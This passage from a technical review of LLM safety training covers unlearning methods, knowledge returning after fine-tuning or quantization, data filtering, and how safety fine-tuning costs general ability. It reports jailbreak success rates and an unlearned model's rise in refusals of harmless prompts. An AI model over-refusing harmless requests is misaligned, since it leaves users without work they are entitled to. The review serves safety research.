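| with CKU | 61.18 | 8.14 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 9.83 | 69 |

CKU preserved general ability better than refusal training, lowering the MT-Bench score on Llama 3 by 1.5% compared with about 10%. However, Shi and colleagues took the refusal training settings from an earlier paper, so a better-tuned version might have lowered the score less. They chose CKU's settings using the GCG attack and the same benchmarks they later reported.

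Differences of a few tenths of a point in the benchmark average mean little. In a separate check on Llama 2, CKU averaged 57.85, higher than the original model. Choosing the frozen neurons at random gave 57.42, so the scoring step seems to matter less than freezing most of the network. Circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a model to divert its internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, averaged 57.45 on Llama 2 and 61.06 on Llama 3, almost as high as CKU.

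CKU defended better than refusal training against AutoDAN and the decoding attack, equally well against AIM, and worse against GCG. When Shi and colleagues ran the decoding attack without a system prompt, it still succeeded about 70% of the time after CKU. They acknowledge that some harmful content may remain in the knowledge CKU preserves.

These rates are weak evidence of what the models know, because Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no refusal keyword. This method would count nonsense as a success and miss replies that apologised before giving useful instructions. Their introduction shows a similar problem, in which an unlearned model's reply includes both a claim of ignorance and some valid suggestions. They didn't retrain the models to see whether the knowledge would come back, and they didn't measure hallucination, the third problem they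 list.

### Knowledge that comes back after unlearning

The missing retraining test matters because knowledge often returns after unlearning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and conclude that methods based on fine-tuning typically hide capabilities without removing them. They cite studies in which hazardous knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data.

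Jin and colleagues recently tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a widely used method. RMU pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and keeps its activity on other text unchanged. On Qwen3.5, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 44.1% and left MMLU at 82.4%. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science portions removed, and WMDP-Bio accuracy rose to 78.3%. Since the new data contained little or no biology, most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the weights after RMU.

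Compression can also undo unlearning, though the effect varies. Developers often shrink a model before release by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values (16 in the 4-bit version). *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that unlearning spreads such small changes over billions of weights that rounding erases them. The paper estimates that the change to a typical weight in Llama 3.1 8B is hundreds of times smaller than the gap between allowed values.

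Their measurements show a much weaker effect than this argument predicts. Gradient ascent lowered the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 76.3% to 26.0%. If rounding had wiped out the changes, accuracy should have returned to about 76%, but it rose only to 31.0%. Most other recoveries in their main results were smaller than this 5-point gain, though the largest, on a cybersecurity test, was 13 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), which reported recovery of up to 83%. Compression evidently poses a greater risk for some combinations of method and model than for others.

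Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether unlearned knowledge remains inside image classifiers. They made the classifiers unlearn one category, such as birds, with each of 12 methods. They then restored the internal features associated with that category, using the original model as a guide, and checked whether recognition came back. With eight of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten category returned to more than 80% in at least one layer. The only method with no recovery on either dataset resets whole layers of the network.

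One of the eight was retraining the pretrained model without any pictures of the category, which is often taken as the ideal form of unlearning. The pretrained model had already learned from a huge collection of images, and training it on a smaller set without birds did not remove that knowledge. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that learned chemistry in pretraining, but Jang and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their test also has a weakness, because it feeds in amplified signals from the original model. A high score shows that the later layers can still use those signals, but doesn't quite show that the unlearned model produces them.

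### Unlearning that spreads to other topics

Other experiments suggest that unlearning can do more than one would expect from its training data. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 different ones. Their method, Safe Unlearning, makes the harmful answers less likely, teaches refusals to the same requests and includes 1,000 ordinary conversations to protect general ability. The refusals are necessary because unlearning the harmful answers doesn't teach a model what to say instead.

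The effect carried over to the unseen requests. With ten handwritten jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies 67.8% of the time before safety training, 54.3% after SFT on refusals and 0.8% after Safe Unlearning. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 74.2%, 27.3% and 1.7%. Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns how to steal may also unlearn how to build a bomb.

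They also measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. On harmful answers to the unseen requests, Llama's perplexity was 1.71 at first and 1.74 after SFT, so learning to refuse had hardly changed how predictable the answers were. After Safe Unlearning, it was about 589,000, far above the 4.5 that corresponds to CKU's threshold.

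A perplexity of 589,000 is worse than random guessing. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A model without any knowledge of the subject would still score far better than that, because it could predict ordinary English. The higher figure means that the model is steering away from particular words, and to do that it has to represent in some way that they fit.

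Many of the phrases that became less likely were general openings, such as "Here are some steps". In one harmful context, the probability of such an opening fell from 35% to almost zero, but in response to a question about Japanese business etiquette it stayed at 93%. The models also kept closely related harmless knowledge. Llama, for example, gave helpful answers to 97 of 100 questions such as how cash machines work and what legal uses a VPN has. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to the way the model represents harmful answers similarly, in a cluster apart from harmless ones. A model that had learned to avoid the whole cluster would behave as theirs did, even if it kept all the underlying facts.

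The ripple effect is therefore good evidence that unlearning generalises better than refusal training as a defence against jailbreaks, but weak evidence that unlearning deletes knowledge. The difference between the two kinds of training also depends partly on settings. DPO with a small $\beta$ raised the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen requests to about 855,000, while DPO with a larger $\beta$ raised it only to 2.2.

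Safe Unlearning barely changed Llama's MMLU score (67.8% to 67.4%), but it raised the model's refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 4.0% to 29.6%. This rise isn't inevitable, since circuit breaking gave similar protection with a refusal rate of 5.2%. Safe Unlearning also worked less well where the harm doesn't depend on a few specific facts. For example, a persuasive article that denies a genocide can be written in many ways, so there is no short list of steps to unlearn.

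### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering avoids the need to remove harmful knowledge later, because the model is never trained on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on unfiltered data and some on data without texts related to biological threats.

The filter can work in two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. This takes very little computing power and clears more than 90% of documents. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to drop. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Running the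 classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated ability. The models also resisted deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool.

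These were small models by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains. Barez and colleagues raise the same possibility for unlearning, since a model that has lost specific facts, such as those about chemical synthesis, can still work them out from the harmless chemistry it has kept.

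*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes good text. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. It also notes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

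Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go a step further and use some of the discarded text. They pretrain on filtered data, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step of gradient ascent on documents that the filter removed. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training continues between the steps and can repair much of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and counted how much medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. The results for their largest model, which has about a billion weights, were:

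| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

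The changes in loss are relative to the unfiltered model, and a higher loss is worse. Loss on general text rose very little under any of the methods. Loss on biology, the subject closest to medicine, rose under all of them, so the side effects are mainly in neighbouring fields.

Undoing the combined method took two million tokens of retraining, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text the model saw in pretraining. With filtering alone, the model caught up after 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as one trained on unfiltered data, and some of that skill is familiarity with how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues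 tested knowledge of specific facts.

### Moving the knowledge into removable experts

Filtering requires developers to pretrain the model again, which is very expensive. It also leaves them with no version that contains the hazardous knowledge, so they can't offer one to verified researchers. Developers can instead store this knowledge in a part of the network that they can detach. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during pretraining and reports a better trade-off than filtering when some documents are mislabeled. Jin and colleagues do it after pretraining, with a method called REX.

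REX works on mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer contains many small MLP blocks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The output of a layer is

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{TopK}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is an expert, $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it, and TopK is the set of experts the router has picked. Qwen3.5 has 256 such experts in each layer and uses eight of them for any one token, plus one that is always on.

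Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to every layer. Each starts as a copy of an existing expert that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During training, hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text can update only the old ones. The new experts are switched off while the model processes general text. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. The developers then delete the new experts and use a light round of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

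A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, supports the idea that knowledge moves into the new experts. Deleting them lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, but deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts barely changed it.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3.5. The fine-tuning is the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data as before.

| Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before fine-tuning | MMLU after |
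|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| REX, new experts attached during fine-tuning and then deleted | 32.4 | 42.8 | 77.2 | 78.7 |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 79.4 |

REX removed more knowledge than RMU and kept more of it from returning, but it reduced general ability more. Jin and colleagues describe the drop in MMLU as less than 3 points, comparing their model with the new experts (80.1%) and without them (77.2%). Compared with the original model, the drop is 5.2 points. As with filtering, the loss was mostly in neighbouring fields. Biology and health subjects make up only 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for between 57% and 75% of the loss across the three models tested on biology.

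On Qwen3.5, deleting the experts lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the RMU clean-up lowered it further to 32.4%. Much of the hazardous knowledge was therefore still in the parts of the network that the public would receive, suppressed by the same kind of unlearning that fine-tuning easily reverses.

The last row of the table matters most for an open model. The 42.8% figure depends on fine-tuning the model with the new experts still attached, so that they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that resurfaces. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The closest test of that situation is the run in which accuracy rose to 63.0%. This is still well below RMU's 78.3%, but more than half of what REX removed had come back.

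### Answers about a topic that has been removed

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can say that it doesn't know or make something up. The multiple-choice tests in these studies don't show which it would do, because they have no "I don't know" option. A model that scores 25% on WMDP-Bio gets three out of four questions wrong, but it can only respond by choosing an answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that unlearned models produce answers acknowledging that they lack the knowledge. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that these answers most often attribute the gap to the training data. This explanation is strictly false, since the training data did cover the topic. Some unlearning methods deliberately train models to give false answers. Barez and colleagues describe one that replaces the names in the Harry Potter books with invented ones, so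 that the model learns to give those instead.

Filtering may carry a higher risk of hallucination, because it makes a topic rare in the pretraining data. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models were more likely to fabricate information about concepts that were rarer in pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites evidence that it can be harder to teach models to refuse questions about a harmful subject when they have seen less of it. A filtered model might therefore try to answer a question about a dangerous virus and get it wrong. The wrong answer would hinder an attacker, but it would also give a vaccine researcher false information presented as fact.

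## How a safety update can damage other abilities

Safety fine-tuning can make a model worse at mathematics, even though the training doesn't reward worse mathematics, because it changes weights that the model also uses for mathematics. The damage depends on the direction of the change and on how far it shifts the model's outputs from what the model would have written without it.

### Conflicting gradients

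A training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the loss. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_{\text{gen}}$ the gradient of the loss on general text. A safety step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$. If the step is small, the general loss changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{gen}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}})$$

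where the dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the safety step also lowers the general loss. If it is negative, the general loss rises.

Suppose a model has two weights, a general gradient of $(3, 1)$ and a safety gradient of $(-2, 4)$. The dot product of the two gradients is $-6 + 4 = -2$, so a safety update with learning rate $\eta$ raises the general loss by $2\eta$. The update lowers the safety loss by $\eta$ times the dot product of the safety gradient with itself, which is $20\eta$.

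Subtracting the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradient removes the conflict:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - \frac{g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{gen}}}{g_{\text{gen}}\cdot g_{\text{gen}}}\; g_{\text{gen}} = (-2, 4) + 0.2\,(3, 1) = (-1.4,\; 4.2)$$

The dot product with the general gradient is now $-4.2 + 4.2 = 0$, so the general loss stays the same to first order. The safety loss still falls by $19.6\eta$, which is 98% of the original progress. The correction removes so little of the progress because the two gradients are almost at right angles, with a cosine of $-0.14$. If the cosine were $-0.9$, only 19% of the progress would remain.

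Researchers have observed such conflicts when training on a user's data and safety data together. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the cosine between the two gradients stayed negative throughout a run in which a quarter of the user's data was harmful, which is unsurprising because harmful answers are the opposite of refusals. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports negative dot products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Both studies aim to protect safety from the user's data, but the conflict works in both directions, because when the dot product is negative, a step that reduces either loss tends to increase the other.

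### Projecting away from general gradients

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to real models with a method called orthogonal gradient projection. They measure the gradient on a small set of general data for each ability they want to protect. Their main version uses two sets of about 200 examples each, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then subtract from every safety gradient any component that lies along either general gradient. The general gradients change as the model trains, so they remeasure them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO.

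The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongReject measures safety, SimpleQA tests recall of short facts, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| SFT on safety data | 90.48 | 0.79 | 72.00 | 57.30 |
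| SFT with general data mixed in | 70.38 | 3.47 | 69.93 | 53.42 |
| SFT with projection | 87.37 | 3.61 | 73.21 | 63.03 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.53 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| SFT, then DPO, with projection | 97.14 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 63.96 |

Projection kept most of the gain in safety and nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions. It helped less on Llama 3.1 8B, where the IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 57.12 after plain SFT and to 60.26 with projection. Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with general data mixed in took just over 4 hours.

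Sun and colleagues' headline figure, the average percentage change across ten benchmarks, is weaker evidence that projection works than the IFEval result. For SFT followed by DPO on Qwen, projection raises this average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%, but about 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA. The model gets very few SimpleQA questions right to begin with, so a fall from 3.33 to 0.53 counts as a loss of 84%. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement.

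### Using directions that general text leaves free

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect the model's internal activity instead of its loss. Each layer multiplies its input by tables of weights. If a general text produces the input $(3, 1)$, then adding $(1, -3)$ to a row of weights changes the output by $3 - 3 = 0$. Niu and colleagues restrict safety training to changes of this kind, which leave the layer's output for general inputs the same.

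The method runs 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the original model and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix, $K$. It then breaks down $KK^\top$ into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly these general inputs use it. It keeps the directions that the inputs barely use, those with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and projects every safety gradient onto them.

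The training uses a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A safety classifier scores the answers. Niu and colleagues drop the usual KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards its less safe starting point.

The next table compares their method with DPO on safety preferences. HarmBench gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, so lower is better. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to reference replies.

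| Model and training | HarmBench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 7.50 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 96.15 |
| with DPO | 5.67 | 57.78 | 62.55 | 93.60 |
| with null-space projection | 0.18 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 93.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 13.83 | 71.71 | 81.65 | 94.35 |
| with DPO | 18.33 | 71.35 | 80.67 | 94.47 |
| with null-space projection | 0.50 | 71.74 | 81.96 | 94.33 |

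DPO is a weak comparison because it made Qwen less safe and differs from Niu and colleagues' method in much more than projection. They also ran GRPO without projection. With no KL penalty, the model became safe but lost considerable general ability, while adding the penalty preserved its ability but it became much less safe. Projection avoided both problems, which is the clearest evidence that the direction of the change matters.

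With projection, each training step took 5% to 8% longer than in GRPO without a KL penalty, and peak memory rose by about 5%. Projection was still more than 20% faster than standard GRPO, which has to calculate the penalty.

### Where the guarantees fail

Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers only the losses they chose to protect. In their DPO runs on Qwen, protecting only helpfulness gave a SimpleQA score of 1.94, while protecting truthfulness as well raised it to 3.35. Projection also lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points when DPO followed SFT, perhaps because neither reference set covers academic knowledge well. The guarantee also soon stops holding unless the general gradients are updated. When they measured these gradients only once, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.50, slightly below the 1.57 of plain DPO.

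Even with perfect gradients, the first-order formula ignores curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes along the step. For a step $\Delta\theta$, curvature adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$ to the general loss, where $H$ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. In the two-weight example, with a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 20 along the projected step, the general loss rises by about 0.02, as much as the conflict would have added without projection.

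The optimiser can also undo the correction. Both derivations assume plain gradient steps, but Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount, $\eta$, though the direction can differ. Given the corrected gradient $(-1.4, 4.2)$, it would change the weights by $(\eta, -\eta)$, and the general loss would rise by $3\eta - \eta = 2\eta$, as before. Developers can avoid this by projecting the rescaled step instead of the gradient.

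Niu and colleagues' condition is stronger in that it doesn't require small steps. Changing the row by $(100, -300)$ also adds nothing to the output for the input $(3, 1)$. If every layer's output stays the same, so does the next layer's input, and the whole model responds to the sampled text as before. But this is exact only for directions with an eigenvalue of zero, and it applies only to text like the sample. Adding general examples to the sample protects more ability but leaves fewer directions for safety training. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety declined.

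The first-order account can't explain some of the results. In Sun and colleagues' DPO runs on Qwen, projection raised the StrongReject score from 63.60 to 72.64. Removing part of a safety gradient can't speed up the first-order fall in the safety loss, so projection must also have changed the course of training in some other way. Sun and colleagues describe gradient conflict as one of several causes of the alignment tax and leave closer measurement of the conflicts to future work.

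### Distance from the model's own answers

Safety training can also do damage by making a model imitate answers it would rarely have written. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with "I can't help with that" 60% of the time, with "I'm sorry" 20% of the time, and by complying the other 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any refusal can remove the harmful replies, which leaves the two refusals at 75% and 25%. SFT on a dataset where every refusal starts with "I'm sorry" pushes that opening towards 100%. Both models would be safe on this request, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.22 in the first case and approaches 1.61 in the second.

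Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this distance largely determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. At the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier ability, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial amount. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

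To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothes. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. KL divergence from the original network on the digit task predicted the forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71.

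A correlation could have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. In the digit task, they worked out which set of correct labels stayed closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting.

On-policy training tends to find such answers by itself, because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four training methods. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods forgot less whether or not they used wrong answers. A supporting theorem shows that on-policy reinforcement learning converges on the perfect solution closest to the starting model.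 It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the set of models training can reach has a mathematical property called convexity, which real networks don't guarantee.

None of these experiments used safety data. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why moving further on one task disrupts others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### Later tests of the distance account

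*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main result in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of its tests. SFT on answers that the model itself had written once, before training began, still caused considerable forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This matters for safety training because developers often generate the refusals in advance.

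*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) challenges Shenfeld and colleagues' finding most directly. They trained the same Qwen model on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more earlier ability than SFT, even though it moved the model further in KL divergence. They suggest that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the model's internal circuits. About 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in the original circuit were still part of it after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, and their reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. Their result limits the use of KL divergence as a general measure of forgetting, but it doesn't refute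 the original finding.

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning because it changes the weights much more. The digit experiment is evidence against this, since the amount of weight change predicted forgetting poorly there. Niu and colleagues' results are also evidence against it, since their projected training changed the weights more than ordinary GRPO did but preserved general ability.

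SFT doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a smaller Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma 3 learned from answers written by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 model forgot much less than Gemma 3, and it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one difficult science test. This fits the distance account, because a Qwen model probably needs to change less to imitate another Qwen model.

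*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this kind of damage. It analyses a simple linear model that can express each correct answer in several styles, such as "4" and "four". If the teacher prefers certain styles, SFT learns that preference along with the answer. The preference then affects the scores on other prompts and can lead the model to a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues prove that this can make the model forget an old task even if every training answer is correct, while reinforcement learning, which rewards all correct styles equally, keeps its accuracy perfect. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between styles and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. A real language model already has strong style preferences, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible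 but not how much it affects real models.

A model can also forget during a reinforcement learning run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. A Llama model learning to code finished an average of 12.4 points below its best level on each problem when the answers were in order, compared with 4.3 points when they were shuffled. The order matters because the model's ability at each stage determines which problems it learns from. Replaying earlier successful answers reduced the forgetting.

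*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy training on safety data. The model writes its own answers, and a frozen copy that also sees an instruction to be safe supplies the target probabilities for each token. On harmful requests, the two models' probabilities differ mostly in the first 10 tokens, so training concentrates there. Ordinary SFT gives every token in a refusal equal weight, including many unrelated to safety.

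Across five reasoning models, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT on safety answers that the models had written in advance. The largest improvement was 8.85 points, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Both methods used the same source of prompts, but they differ in where the training answers come from and in the form of the loss. The comparison therefore supports on-policy safety training but doesn't prove that distance alone explains the benefit.

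### What theory says about the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much training for safety and for another ability can interfere. They start with a model that has already had safety training and fine-tune it on a new task. To preserve safety, they add the loss on a safety dataset, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If training finds the best possible solution, the model's shortfall on the new task, $G_f$, satisfies

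$$G_f \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat{\mathcal D}(x)\; \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big]$$

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$ is prompt $x$'s share of the safety data, and the divergence compares the safety data's answers, $\hat\mu$, with those of the new task, $\mu_f$. If shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, the divergence between their answers is 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss on the new task is at most 0.1 above its minimum. If the datasets share no prompts, the loss is at its minimum.

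The proof of that last result makes the strong assumption that a single model can give the ideal task answer to every task prompt and the ideal safety answer to every other prompt. This rules out the kind of interference in the two-weight example, where improving one set of answers worsens another because they share weights. The formula is also an upper bound on the damage, so it doesn't show that any must occur.

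Chen, Shen and colleagues also consider keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the safe model. Their bound on how much safety the model loses grows with that distance and with how sharply the safety loss changes nearby. Their bound for the new task guarantees an improvement of at least $\|g\|^2/(2L)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss and $L$ is an upper limit on that loss's curvature. As printed, this can't hold for every distance. With $\|g\| = L = 1$, it gives an improvement of 0.5 even if the weights may move only 0.1, which would typically allow an improvement of about 0.1. The bound needs the extra condition that the permitted distance is at least $\|g\|/L$.

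Their experiments support the role of overlap but provide little evidence about safety, because the "safety" data were general instructions from a dataset called Orca. Fine-tuning on code, which has little in common with Orca, gave the smallest shortfall on the new task, while fine-tuning on general instructions similar to Orca's gave a larger one.

### Why safety may be easier to erase

An older study suggests that later training damages safety more than safety training damages other abilities. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B on an ability task and a safety task in sequence, in both orders. They tested all nine pairings of three ability tasks, covering school science and common sense, with three safety tasks. Later safety training lowered accuracy on the ability tasks by an average of 3.8 percentage points,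 while later ability training lowered accuracy on the safety tasks by an average of 17.9 points. Accuracy fell more on the safety task in every pair, though in some the difference was only a few points.

Ung and colleagues explain this with the curvature term. Once a model has finished learning a task, the gradient of that task's loss is close to zero, so the first-order conflict almost disappears. What remains is

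$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where $A$ is the first task, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during the second, and $\rho(H)$ is the largest curvature of the first task's loss. If the loss curves sharply, even a small later change can undo the training. Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper curvature than the ability tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, although this comparison covers only six tasks.

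The safety tasks were also unlike most safety fine-tuning. In one, the model labelled statements as toxic or not, and in another it answered multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias. The largest losses were on those two tasks, while the task of writing safe replies lost less than 5 points in every pair. The asymmetry may therefore be smaller for refusals. Retraining on 5% of the safety data restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

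## How much general ability chat models lose

Published measurements range from a loss of 18 points on a reading test to a slight gain. The best known date from 2021 to 2023. The models tested are obsolete, but the experiments are still useful because each one changed something different in the training.

### Early measurements

An alignment tax is general ability that a model loses through alignment training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described it as a general concern and measured it for a very light intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words placed before each task. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did noticeably better.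 On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size.

Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, by teaching the model without the prompt to match the probabilities it gave with the prompt. Performance on Lambada again fell only slightly. But none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant resisting a harmful request, so the drop reflects learning a helpful manner more than learning to be safe. The team warned that heavier methods might reduce performance more.

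*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger loss of general ability. The researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using SFT and then RLHF. The table shows results for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights, with a few solved examples in each test prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests common sense, and RTE tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

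| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

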